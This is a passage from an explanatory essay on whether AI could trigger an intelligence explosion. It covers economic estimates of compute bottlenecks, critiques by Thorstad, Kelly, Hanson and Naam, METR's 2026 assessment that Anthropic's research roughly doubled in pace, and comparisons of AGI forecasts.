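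The baseline estimate counts the total computing power used for research. It gives σ = 2.58, which means researchers and chips replace each other easily. The alternative counts how many experiments a company could run at close to the size of its leading models. Larger models need larger experiments, so the same chips can run fewer of them. This version gives σ = −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the theory, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that researchers and chips are perfect complements and neither can replace the other.

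The answers conflict because computing became either cheaper or more expensive relative to wages, depending on how one measures it. A unit of computing power became much cheaper, and companies used far more of it per employee, as if they were substituting computing for labor. But models grew so quickly that a test near full scale became more expensive relative to wages. Companies paid for such tests anyway, and wages made up a shrinking share of their costs, as one would expect if companies can't do without experiments.

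The estimate near zero relies on weak data. Whitfill and Wu had no direct record of research computing, so they used a press report that OpenAI spent one dollar on it for every three on training in 2024, and applied that ratio to all four companies in all years. This assumption keeps the number of frontier experiments constant, so they acknowledge that the estimate "could be badly wrong".

The baseline has problems too. The staff numbers include people who do no research, and many of the wages come from job advertisements and salary websites. Adjusting for the size of training runs also changed the result completely, though it should have made no difference if the baseline described research correctly. The study doesn't settle whether computing power would stop an explosion, but it shows that anyone confident either way must have a view about how far researchers can rely on small experiments.

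Small experiments are also the most promising way around the bottleneck. If a test at a thousandth of full scale reliably predicts what happens at full scale, the same chips can run a thousand times as many useful tests. Whitfill and Wu hold constant how small a test can be, relative to full scale, and still be useful. If AI researchers kept getting better at predicting from small tests, they could run more useful experiments as the software improved. More efficient algorithms alone would not have this effect, because they increase the effective computing power for tests and for the frontier model in equal proportion, so the number of frontier experiments stays the same.

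Companies can also buy more chips, the slower route that *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* models, but time can limit research even when there are enough chips. The growth model already allows for researchers getting in one another's way, and Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* adds a limit on how far people or machines can split research into parallel tasks. If one experiment's result determines what to try next, even a million researchers have to wait for it. AI that thinks faster shortens the gaps between experiments, but not a training run that takes the chips a month.

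### Thorstad's case against sustained growth

Thorstad grants more than many critics do, accepting for the sake of argument that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines may come close to the human level. But he denies that their intelligence would then grow fast enough, for long enough, to produce a singularity.

The claim Thorstad attacks requires intelligence to keep growing at an accelerating rate until machines exceed humans by orders of magnitude, as in Chalmers's comparison with a mouse. Even rapid exponential growth may be too slow for what people usually mean by an explosion. A thousandfold increase takes almost 350 years at 2% a year, and 20 years if intelligence doubles every two years. Most advocates therefore assume hyperbolic growth, which becomes infinite in a finite time. Thorstad cites an example from *Superintelligence* (2014), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom,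 in which intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold within 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months.

Thorstad argues that a claim like this starts with a low probability and so needs strong evidence. A period of fast growth is not enough, because fast growth often ends. World population grew from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and a 1960 model fitted the trend with a curve that reached infinity on 13 November 2026. In 2019 the United Nations projected that population would level off at around 11 billion by 2100, and its later projections are lower.

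He then gives reasons to expect AI progress to slow down as well. Good ideas become scarce, and a single bottleneck is enough to hold back the whole process. Chips also face physical and financial limits. The best ones already use transistors only about ten times as wide as an atom, packing more transistors into the same space produces more heat, and new factories cost billions of dollars.

His remaining reason is that intelligence seems to grow much more slowly than the hardware behind it. The number of transistors in the best circuits rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, but few people would say computers became 33 million times more intelligent. Thorstad cites work by Neil Thompson and colleagues on chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the search for oil. In all five, the computing power used grew exponentially while performance improved linearly. If this holds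 in general, exponential growth in intelligence would require even faster growth in computing power.

#### His replies to Chalmers and Bostrom

Chalmers's proportionality thesis is that better designers produce proportionately better systems. He supports it by comparing Alan Turing with an average person. He says a relatively small difference in ability explains why Turing designed a computer while the average person designed nothing important.

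Thorstad objects that one case from the first years of computing is weak evidence about the hundredth round of self-improvement. Easy discoveries were still available then, so it is the most favourable case Chalmers could have picked. Thorstad also thinks the example rests on a confusion between intelligence and skill at design. Some of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than he was but could not have designed a computer. If the thesis is about design skill instead, the example still fails, because it isn't obvious that Turing's machines could design anything.

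In Bostrom's argument, the rate at which intelligence improves equals optimization power, the quality-weighted design effort, divided by recalcitrance, the effort that one further unit of improvement takes. If optimization power is high while recalcitrance stays low, the result is an intelligence explosion. Thorstad criticizes the reasons Bostrom gives for expecting this. He says that some restate the hope of an explosion without adding much detail, others misread historical trends, and the plausible ones describe ordinary improvements that would not obviously last.

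One such case starts with a computer emulation of a human brain. Engineers could simplify the first emulation to make it run faster, or emulate other people with different skills. Thorstad agrees that these gains might come quickly, but he sees no reason for them to continue until they reach superintelligence. He notes that Bostrom himself expects diminishing returns. Bostrom also suggests improving a system by letting it absorb a huge collection of text, such as the Library of Congress. Developers of language models have since done something very similar, with excellent results. But people took centuries to write that text, and a developer gets the gain from adding it to the training data only once.

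#### What has changed since

Some of Thorstad's case depends on the state of AI when he wrote, around 2024. He said advocates of an explosion had not produced any plausible measure of performance that showed sustained exponential growth. METR's time horizon, which Tadepalli uses, is now a candidate, since the length of task that AI can complete has doubled many times. The measure covers a limited set of tasks, and the computing power behind the models has also grown exponentially, so it doesn't show that performance grows faster than its inputs. But it does count against the claim that performance can at best rise in a straight line.

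His objection about Turing's machines is also out of date as applied to AI, because current systems contribute to the design of their successors. In 2025, for example, AlphaEvolve found algorithmic improvements that cut a language model's training time by 1%. A defender of Chalmers could now compare how much successive models add to AI research instead of relying on one exceptional mathematician. That would be much better evidence, but only about the part of the curve that AI has already passed.

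The demand for extraordinary evidence is also somewhat less justified. Machines that help improve machines were mostly speculative when Bostrom wrote, but even sceptics now accept that they exist. The starting probability of an intelligence explosion should therefore be higher, though nobody can say by how much.

The rest of the case doesn't depend on recent facts about AI. Easy discoveries still come first, a process that mixes fast and slow steps still has to wait for the slow ones, and physical limits are no further away than they were. These points count heavily against growth through many orders of magnitude, but much less against Chan and colleagues' claim that AI might compress years of progress into months. Thorstad himself says that diminishing returns may not seriously threaten research that goes only "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond current knowledge. A few years of ordinary progress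 in AI could fall within that range and still change a great deal.

### Is intelligence one quantity?

Thorstad sets aside a more basic objection, made by the writer Kevin Kelly in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (2017). Kelly argues that intelligence is not a single scale with mice near the bottom, humans higher up and machines about to overtake them. He thinks minds combine many kinds of thinking in different proportions, so one system can be far better than a person at arithmetic and far worse at something else. He also sees no evidence that any of these abilities can grow without limit.

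François Chollet, an AI researcher, made a related case the same year in *The implausibility of intelligence explosion*. He argues that every intelligence is specialised for the problems and surroundings it developed in. A human brain achieves little without a body, a language and the tools and knowledge left by other people. On this view, the brain is only one part of what solves problems, so improving it alone soon stops helping. He also points out that scientists already improve their own tools, and that this has not led to runaway progress.

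Chollet later proposed a definition that makes the objection easier to assess. As Thorstad describes it, intelligence is how efficiently a system acquires new skills across a range of tasks, allowing for its prior knowledge and amount of experience. Intelligence in this sense isn't tied to one subject, and a machine could have more of it than a person. It also seems to have a ceiling, because a learner can't get more information from its experience than the experience contains.

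The economist Robin Hanson considers the number of dimensions intelligence has to be one of the main points in dispute. In *How Low-Dimensional Is Intelligence?*, he asks whether AI that becomes superhuman in a few areas could then easily learn all the others, or whether developers would have to put great effort into each one. Mathematics offers some support for both answers. A country that trained its students only in mathematics and gave the best of them its most important jobs might do fairly well, since people who learn mathematics easily tend to learn other hard things easily. But a country would not get rich by selling mathematical advice to the world, because there is too little demand for such advice and mathematical skill is of too little use in other work.

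Hanson bets that smarter people mostly have better brain hardware rather than a few general tricks. If he is right, there may be no trick AI could discover to become good at everything, and excellent results in mathematics and programming would be weak evidence of its ability in medicine or management.

Kelly and Hanson haven't shown that the loop will stop, because the loop only needs AI to be good at AI research. Even if intelligence has a hundred dimensions, progress along the few that matter for that work could still accelerate. They may still be right about superintelligence, since their objection raises doubt about whether runaway improvement in AI research would lead to machines that surpass people at nearly everything.

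Language models are some evidence against the strong version of Kelly's view, because one system trained mainly on text can write essays and programs and do mathematics. They are also some evidence for Hanson's view, because they have progressed much faster in subjects where a computer can check the answer.

### The comparison with mathematics

Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast about AI, thinks this unevenness points towards an explosion. Earlier in 2026 he would have said superintelligence was "the better part of a decade" away. He writes in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) that AI as good as the best human AI researchers is at most a couple of years away, and possibly only months. He expects the resulting progress to produce AI that equals the best human experts in every field by 2030.

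Patel's argument starts from how abruptly AI improved at mathematics. In 2023, leading models could not reliably add four-digit numbers. In 2026, by his account, AI took 88 hours to solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven that each carry a million-dollar prize. He sees the same pattern in competitive programming. Where a computer can check answers and a model can practise on thousands of problems, AI has gone from worse than most people to better than the best within a few years.

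Patel argues that AI research has the same properties. A change to a training method either improves the model's results or doesn't, so developers can train AI to find such changes. He also thinks much of the work suits current systems, which can keep working on a problem for a very long time and connect ideas from neighbouring fields. Once AI systems match the best human researchers, he expects each one to do about fifty times as much work in a week as a human. Most of that comes from working ten times as fast for all 168 hours of the week instead of 40, which gives a factor of 42.

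AI's progress in mathematics is a good reply to anyone who thinks AI will never do original research. A few years ago, many people would have said it would never do research mathematics. This progress also weakens the argument that a breakthrough is far off because progress is slow, since AI's results in mathematics went from poor to excellent in a short time.

The comparison is weaker on the point that matters most for an explosion, which is how much computing power checking takes. A computer can often check a formal proof in minutes. Checking an idea about how to train a large model requires training a model, and a large one if the idea only works at scale. That takes far more computing power, which the loop does not produce. With the formula used earlier, fifty times as much labour on the same chips gives 16 times the research effort at σ = 2 and slightly less than twice the effort at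 σ = 0.5. Patel's fiftyfold figure would therefore lead to very different speeds depending on σ, which Whitfill and Wu could not determine.

His point about neighbouring fields also has a limit. He expects automated researchers to find many easy improvements that people have missed. They may well do so, which would produce a burst of progress, but easy improvements run out, and faster researchers would use them up sooner. Progress would keep accelerating only if each batch of discoveries led to enough new ones.

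*Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) answers a reader who uses AI at work every day and sees nothing like what the essay describes. Patel replies that he has argued for a year and a half that models are less productive because they lack basic learning abilities. He thinks it is naive to assume that a system can automate all office work just because it is as capable as GPT-6. AI research could be an exception if its results are as easy to check as he believes, so the reader's experience doesn't refute his forecast. But it is a reason to judge the forecast by results in AI research rather than by how impressive the mathematics looks.

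### How strong the loop is now

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Wu, 2026) is the most systematic attempt to put these pieces together. Tom Cunningham and Parker Whitfill, two of the paper's authors, explain in a note for METR (2026) that they want to forecast how capable AI will become and whether its progress will accelerate. The paper models AI progress as a network of causes. Better AI does more research, research improves algorithms, and better algorithms make better AI. Each link has an elasticity, the percentage by which one thing rises when the one before it rises by 1%. The strength of a loop is the product of the elasticities around it.

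Suppose a loop has three links with invented elasticities of 0.8, 0.75 and 1, whose product is 0.6. An outside improvement of 10% then produces a further gain of 6% after one pass around the loop, then 3.6%, then about 2.2%. The gains keep shrinking, and with the original 10% they compound to about 27%, more than double the original improvement. If the product were above 1, each gain would be larger than the one before. The simple growth model has only one loop, and its product is r.

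This also shows why a single weak link matters so much. AI may become excellent at suggesting experiments, but if scarce chips mean the results improve algorithms only slightly, the product stays low. The nine economists separate "narrow" from "broad" capabilities for a similar reason. AI could keep improving at the benchmarks that companies use for AI research without becoming much more useful in the rest of the economy. This is a version of Hanson's worry.

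Wu and her co-authors calculate from existing data that the loops are still too weak for a self-sustaining acceleration but seem to be getting stronger. They call this a back-of-the-envelope calculation. The futurist Ramez Naam, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, thinks the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. Both results are compatible with Tadepalli's finding that both of his conditions held in 49% of his simulations. Tadepalli asks whether AI progress could sustain an explosion if recent trends in capability and efficiency continue, while Wu and her co-authors ask how strong the loops are today. A loop that is too weak now can cross the threshold later as AI takes over more of the work.

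How much later depends on quantities that outsiders can barely observe, so the economists list measurements that AI companies could make and publish. Ho and Whitfill argue in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* that the debate rests on shakier data and assumptions than most people realise, and that experiments are the best way to improve it. For instance, a company could give comparable teams the same research problem but different amounts of computing power, then vary the number of AI assistants as well. If extra assistants made up for a shortage of chips, computing power would be less of a bottleneck than many critics expect. If the teams with few chips fell behind however many assistants they had, adding millions more would not help much either.

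## How near is it, on the evidence of late 2026?

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, is the most direct evidence so far on whether AI is speeding up AI research. AI companies keep most of the data about their own research private, but Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, let METR examine it for eleven weeks. METR concluded that Anthropic now improves its models about twice as fast as it did before October 2025, and that AI probably accounts for most of the difference. This speedup is far smaller than an intelligence explosion would produce, though progress would have to double on the way to one.

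### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's estimate took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR held about fifteen interviews and examined Anthropic's internal data on benchmarks, training runs, headcount and the use of AI. Anthropic didn't pay METR but gave it free use of its models, mostly for analysing the data. METR didn't ask to test the unreleased models itself, so Anthropic supplied all the scores for them.

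The central measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's internal version of Epoch AI's capability index, which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

Even linear growth on such an index means very fast growth in what models can do. Naam cites Epoch's rule of thumb that each five-point gain on the public index corresponds to about one doubling of METR's time horizon. At 14 points a year, the horizon doubles every 4.3 months. At 1.9 times that rate, it would double about every 2.3 months, if the rule still holds and also applies to Anthropic's index.

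The confidence interval makes the result look more certain than it is. Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Building an index also requires an assumption about how the difficulty of the tasks is distributed, which determines how many points a given improvement is worth. Under other assumptions, most of which fitted the data about equally well, METR got estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. That range runs from hardly any acceleration at Anthropic to progress almost three times as fast as before.

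When METR included models from all developers, its estimate fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports that METR gave two possible reasons for the gap, which are that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. METR also says Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, in which case part of the later speed-up is a return to a normal pace.

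METR based its overall judgment on more than the index. Most of the team thought the true figure was about 2, though some disagreed, and they would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3. Their judgment covers only well-specified tasks. The journalists Chan and Huamani, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, describe these as tasks that software or a language model can grade, unlike "messy" tasks, which are harder to define. Deciding which research question to spend a year on is a messy task, and the index contains little evidence about it.

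#### A one-off jump or a new trend

Before METR's report, the best evidence of acceleration came from a single model, Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic had fitted a trend line to the scores of its leading models up to Claude Opus 4.6, and the line rose by about 13.6 points a year. Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above it, which put the model about five months ahead of the trend. But Claude Opus 4.7, released afterwards, was only 1.0 point above the line, within the margin of error.

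One possible explanation was that Mythos Preview was a bigger model. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* noted that it seemed to belong to a new tier, larger than the Opus models. If Anthropic had used more computing power than the trend predicted, progress might slow towards its old pace once computing power returned to trend.

The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR saw data on three unreleased models, which it calls Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. Anthropic finished training them in July, August to September, and September to October, respectively. The data made a lasting change of pace look more likely than a single jump, and raised METR's estimate of the acceleration. The system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 (Anthropic's document on the model's abilities and risks) had put the acceleration at 1.7. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto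 freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure is higher because it includes the newer models.

METR is also confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Anthropic's training compute has kept growing and presumably still accounts for much of the progress. But according to METR, that growth did not speed up, so something else must explain why progress did.

#### What Anthropic withheld

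METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information before publication, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions and say which ones depended on the removed evidence. METR acknowledges that the public has to rely on its judgment much more than would be ideal, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to fit the evidence together.

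Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but thought revealing what drives the speed-up would give other companies "a roadmap" for going faster. That worry is reasonable, and also convenient for a company about to sell shares to the public. Either way, an outsider should put more weight on the measurement of 1.9 and its known weaknesses than on the claim that hidden evidence supports it.

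### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%, but calls this guess substantially uncertain. Anthropic's staff did not agree on a figure. METR thinks other causes probably played a large role in late 2025 and that AI's share has grown since. One researcher said hiring was probably the biggest factor.

If the pace is 1.9 times the old one and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, then AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old one. If the pace is only 1.4 times the old one, the same share gives about 1.3. So someone who doubts the index can accept METR's view of the cause and still think the effect is small.

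Brinsa describes one of the interviews, in which a researcher said that testing an idea used to take a day or two of programming, so the team never ran some experiments. Now that AI writes the code, they test many more ideas. Staff described AI mainly as an assistant to human researchers, though METR saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon play a larger role. In McCandlish's summary, AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training on its own.

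Staff give much higher figures for their own productivity. In informal Slack polls, they estimated that Anthropic's best internal model made them about 12 times as productive in October, twice the gain they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. METR treated this as very weak evidence because people answered by clicking an emoji.

Such claims had already met with scepticism. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, by the AI risk research organisation Redwood Research, examined an earlier claim of a fourfold gain. If the claim were true, Anthropic would be just as happy to give up AI entirely in exchange for every technical employee doing four hours of work in each hour, including meetings, thinking and writing as well as coding. Redwood considered that very unlikely. In a May survey of AI users by METR (2026), respondents reported a median threefold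 gain in speed but only a 1.4- to twofold gain in the value of their work, and METR gave reasons to suspect that even these figures were too high.

Suppose the staff are right anyway, and AI made them 12 times as productive and sped up progress 1.7 times. Twelvefold is about three and a half doublings, so each doubling of productivity would have raised the pace by only 16%. If productivity really rose fourfold, each doubling raised the pace by 30%. For the same speedup, the larger the productivity gain, the less of the extra work seems to have turned into better models. A bottleneck in experiments and training runs could explain this pattern. Timing could also explain part of it, because work done in October can't improve a model that finished training in August.

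METR looked for bottlenecks directly and found no sign of a significant bottleneck in algorithms, data, training or experiments that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. Anthropic redacted the analysis behind this finding. METR also says its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it learned more, and it is not confident in its current view. The finding is most useful as evidence against predictions that progress is about to stop. It is weaker evidence on how well computing power and researchers can replace each other, which Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate, because progress could continue at twice the old rate even if chips prevented it from ever reaching ten times the old rate.

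### Anthropic's own figures

Anthropic began publishing its own evidence well before METR's visit. *When AI builds itself*, published in June, reported that each of the company's engineers was adding eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in earlier years. It said that this "is almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", since lines of code measure quantity rather than quality.

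Assuming that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, METR researcher Thomas Kwa (2026) found that the eightfold increase in code more than doubled a researcher's total output in every standard economic model he tried. Others at METR disagree with his assumptions and his conclusion. The formula from the previous section shows how much the result depends on the assumptions. If σ is 1 and code has a weight of one third in research, eight times as much code with everything else unchanged exactly doubles output. If half of the new code is padding or throwaway scripts, useful code increases fourfold and output rises by only 59%.

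In another test, each new model has to make a piece of training code run faster. Tom's Hardware reports that Claude Opus 4 made it about three times as fast in May 2025, and that Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. The task matters to AI research, but it is a single well-defined task with an automatic score, the kind on which you would expect AI to do best. Tom's Hardware also notes that the figures are unaudited and that Anthropic published them days after filing to go public.

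The public version of Anthropic's August Risk Report said that AI had significantly sped up the company's research, but had not yet doubled its speed. According to Benzinga (2026), Anthropic was less confident of this than before because models had begun to score too close to the maximum on its most concrete tests for those tests to measure further improvement.

METR also read the private version. Brinsa reports that the private version's central estimate was just below 2, and that Anthropic thought this more likely too high than too low but still called a true figure above 2 plausible. One of the leading indicators implied 1.97. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR as saying that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration". The difference between 1.97 and "not yet 2" is far smaller than the uncertainty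 in either, so Anthropic's wording was defensible, but it gave readers the impression of a much larger gap.

Anthropic's safety policy sets thresholds for how much AI may speed up its research before the company has to respond. The size of the speed-up is uncertain, so people can dispute whether a threshold has been crossed. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the models the company had on 15 July were low, but thinks those models may already have crossed the early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but describes the investigation as her colleagues' work, said it looked as if Anthropic had already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

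| Estimate | Acceleration |
|---|---|
| METR, index of Anthropic's models | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR, same index under other assumptions | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| METR, with all developers' models included | 1.4 |
| METR, overall judgment | About 2; 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |
| Anthropic, August Risk Report (public version) | Significant, but below 2 |
| Anthropic, one indicator in the private version | 1.97 |
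| Anthropic, Claude Opus 5.5 system card (September) | At least 1.5 |
| Anthropic, Claude Haiku 5.5 system card | 1.7 |

Most of these figures come from overlapping data, so their agreement is worth less than eight separate measurements would be.

In September Anthropic also published an R&D Automation Index, which measures how much of its research Claude carries out and how independently. The share that Claude "leads", under human supervision, rose from less than 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. Claude collaborates on or leads more than 90% of the tasks. Naam points out that none of the tasks were rated as completed autonomously by AI. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings, so the index could rise just because the models rated more generously.

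Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI forecasts, extended the trend and predicted that Claude would lead Anthropic's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, thezvi). The first half of the forecast is a fair reading of the graph. The second half needs other evidence, because the share of tasks that Claude finishes without people has been zero throughout, so the graph can't show when it will start to rise. McCandlish promised a report "in the coming weeks" with Anthropic's own analysis of how fast it is progressing and where it stands against its safety policy.

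### Naam's critique

Naam published his case against an imminent explosion on 27 September, a little over five weeks before METR's report. He divides self-improvement into five types, from AI that makes human researchers more productive (Type 1) to a runaway loop that ends in superintelligence (Type 5). In the types between, AI works with increasing autonomy but still faces diminishing returns. He sees real progress on Type 1 and on Type 2, in which powerful models help to train smaller ones. He has seen no clear evidence of Type 3 and none at all of Type 4. He expects autonomous self-improvement to arrive eventually, but doubts that it will lead to Type 5 without a major conceptual breakthrough.

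Much of his evidence comes from OpenAI. In *Research acceleration*, published in September, OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern", a system that, under human direction, can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. The same report showed how often OpenAI's models completed real research tasks with and without human help. On tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, they succeeded without help 86% of the time. Naam estimates that they succeeded 80% of the time on tasks of roughly 15 minutes, and that this task length had not clearly increased by July.

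On benchmarks, the same kind of model looks much more capable. METR estimated that Mythos Preview succeeds at 80% of coding tasks that take people three hours. Using Epoch's rule of thumb, Naam estimates 80% horizons of about 4 hours for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 11 hours for GPT-6 Astra, which are about 16 and 44 times the horizon inside OpenAI. He admits that the tasks differ but thinks the gap is too large for that to explain all of it.

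To replace researchers, AI would have to complete long chains of tasks, so small improvements in reliability on each task matter a lot. If a four-hour project consisted of sixteen 15-minute tasks, and a model had an 86% chance of getting each one right, it would get all sixteen right about 9% of the time. At 99% per task, it would finish about 85% of such projects. These figures are too pessimistic for real systems, which can notice a mistake and try again.

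The models' success rate at OpenAI may also have stayed flat because staff choose which tasks to give them. As models improve, people may hand over harder 15-minute tasks or step in sooner when they see a better way, so the rate could stay level while the models become much more useful. OpenAI could test this by giving old and new models the same tasks. Until somebody does, the 15-minute figure is good evidence that models still need help with real research, but weaker evidence that they have stopped improving at it.

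#### What METR's report changes

Naam's claim that there is no sign of acceleration has weakened more since September than any other point. METR found such a sign at Anthropic, using data on unreleased models that Naam could not have seen. Mowshowitz argues that someone who looked only at public models could still describe Mythos Preview as a single step in an otherwise unchanged trend, but that the unreleased models rule this out. "Rule out" is too strong, because one of METR's own variants gives 1.1, but Naam's claim is now much harder to defend.

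Public results across all companies still look more like Naam's description. The best score on Epoch AI's index rose from 150 with GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 with GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, or about 16 points a year. Epoch puts the trend since September 2024 at about 14 points a year, so the recent rate is at most slightly above it. Smith describes the same trend as a steady, rapid rise.

AI progress did accelerate earlier, however. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several curves to four measures of capability and compared how well each curve predicted data it had not been fitted to. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, which Epoch attributes to reasoning models (models that work through a problem at length before answering). Epoch dates the faster pace on its index to about April 2024. The change came from a new way of training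 models rather than from machines doing research, which shows that progress can speed up without a feedback loop.

Anthropic can accelerate while the public frontier does not, because the public index doesn't include its unreleased models and because a company that starts behind its rivals has to improve faster than the frontier to catch up. The effect METR measured may therefore show up in public scores over the coming months, or it may be partly specific to Anthropic.

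Naam also argued that companies need exponentially more resources, and perhaps better AI, just to keep up the pace. METR's evidence addresses only part of this argument. Anthropic's progress sped up even though its training compute did not grow any faster, so training compute does not explain the change. But the company kept adding chips and staff, and nobody knows what its progress would have been without them. If AI did raise the pace to 1.7 times, it did more than keep progress from slowing, but if the true acceleration was 1.1, it may have done little more than make up for ideas getting harder to find.

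His point about autonomy stands. Anthropic's researchers told METR that people still direct the work and AI assists them, and OpenAI's data show much the same. His claim that the loop is five to ten times too weak to sustain itself also stands for now, because METR measured the pace of progress, not the strength of the loop. A company could double its pace by adopting a very good tool and then never speed up further. In a self-sustaining loop, the pace would keep rising, from 2 to 3 to 5 times the old rate, without ever-larger additions of staff and chips. METR mentions evidence that some growth rates have recently increased further, but a few months of data aren't enough to distinguish a loop from the ordinary spread of a new tool through a company.

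Smith mentions a follow-up in which Naam argues that swarms of AI agents are less effective than many people believe. This matters for Chan and colleagues' estimate that OpenAI could run millions of AI researchers at once. If a million agents achieve little more than a thousand do, we can infer little about the speed of progress from the number of agents.

### Forecasts and their definitions

The main forecasts give dates for systems that could come before the singularity, not for the singularity itself. Those systems differ a great deal.

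The earliest dates are for automating AI research. Todd's extrapolation has it nearly complete by the end of 2027. Mowshowitz says that a naive extrapolation of METR's result puts full recursive self-improvement, with no human help, less than a year away, but he lists several ways this could be wrong. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, though a company's goal for its own product is only weak evidence that it will succeed. Patel forecasts that AI will equal the best AI researchers within two years.

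Other forecasts concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually meaning AI that can do most of what people can do. On the forecasting website Metaculus, the community's estimates in late July 2026 were August 2028 for "weakly general" AI and October 2032 for the first general AI system. To count as weakly general, a single system has to pass a version of the Turing test, do well at a reading test and school mathematics, and learn an old video game. To meet the later definition, it has to pass a much harder Turing test, do well on programming and exam questions, and be able to assemble a model car from instructions. Much the same community answered both questions, so the four-year gap comes almost entirely from the definitions.

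The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a panel of experts in April and May. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), it reports a median date for AGI of 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting events. Under its definition, AGI must be better than a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, so a system that outperformed nearly all programmers, lawyers and accountants but not therapists would not qualify.

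These dates also assume that AGI arrives before 2100, and the experts' median probability of that was 80%. If half of that 80% falls before 2050, the chance of AGI by 2050 is about 40% rather than 50%, though combining two medians this way is only approximate. The date by which the experts think AGI more likely than not is therefore later than 2050.

The clearest example of how much wording matters comes from a survey of researchers that AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, carried out in late 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the results. Assuming that science would continue without major disruption, the researchers' combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2047. When the question was about every occupation instead of every task,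 the forecast did not reach 50% until 2116. An occupation consists of tasks, so the second date should not be later than the first, yet it is 69 years later.

| Forecast | What has to happen | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Todd | Nearly full automation of Anthropic's research | End of 2027 (plausible) |
| OpenAI | An automated AI researcher | March 2028 (goal) |
| Metaculus | One system passes four tests, including a Turing test | August 2028 |
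| Metaculus | One system passes harder tests, including assembling a model car | October 2032 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | AI beats 90th-percentile professionals in all mainly non-physical occupations, if this happens before 2100 | 2047 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | Same | 2050 |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply | 2047 |
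| AI Impacts, 2023 | Machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply | 2116 |

The AI Impacts figures are old by the standards of this field, and they were already changing quickly. The 2022 survey put the date for AI doing every task at 2060, and the survey a year later put it 13 years earlier. Naam, who expects no explosion soon, cites the Forecasting Research Institute's own finding that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress. That is a reason to move the later dates somewhat closer, but it doesn't establish how much closer. Forecasters who underestimated benchmark scores have not necessarily underestimated how soon AI will replace a therapist.

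Definitions explain a large part of the spread but not all of it. Metaculus requires a robot that can build a model car, whereas the Forecasting Research Institute leaves out mainly physical work, yet the Metaculus date is some 18 years earlier. Part of the reason is that passing a handful of tests is much easier than beating good professionals at every office job. Another possible reason is that Metaculus users choose which questions to answer, and may follow AI more closely or be more excited about it than an invited panel. Separating these causes would require asking both groups the same question.

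People can disagree just as much about a forecast whose wording is settled. *AI 2027*, a scenario that a group of forecasters published in April 2025, describes AI taking over AI research during 2027. Mowshowitz thinks METR's twofold speed-up puts reality several months ahead of that scenario. Naam thinks reality is far behind it, because the scenario had AI succeeding at 80% of 11-hour tasks by July 2026, and he finds that OpenAI's AI reaches that success rate only on 15-minute tasks. Mowshowitz is looking at how fast a company moves when people and AI work together, and Naam at how long AI can work without help. AI could keep speeding up companies for years while still needing help, in which case the scenario's predictions about faster research would come true well before its predictions about research without people.

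## When is a comparison with another technology evidence about AI, and how do comparisons shape expectations?

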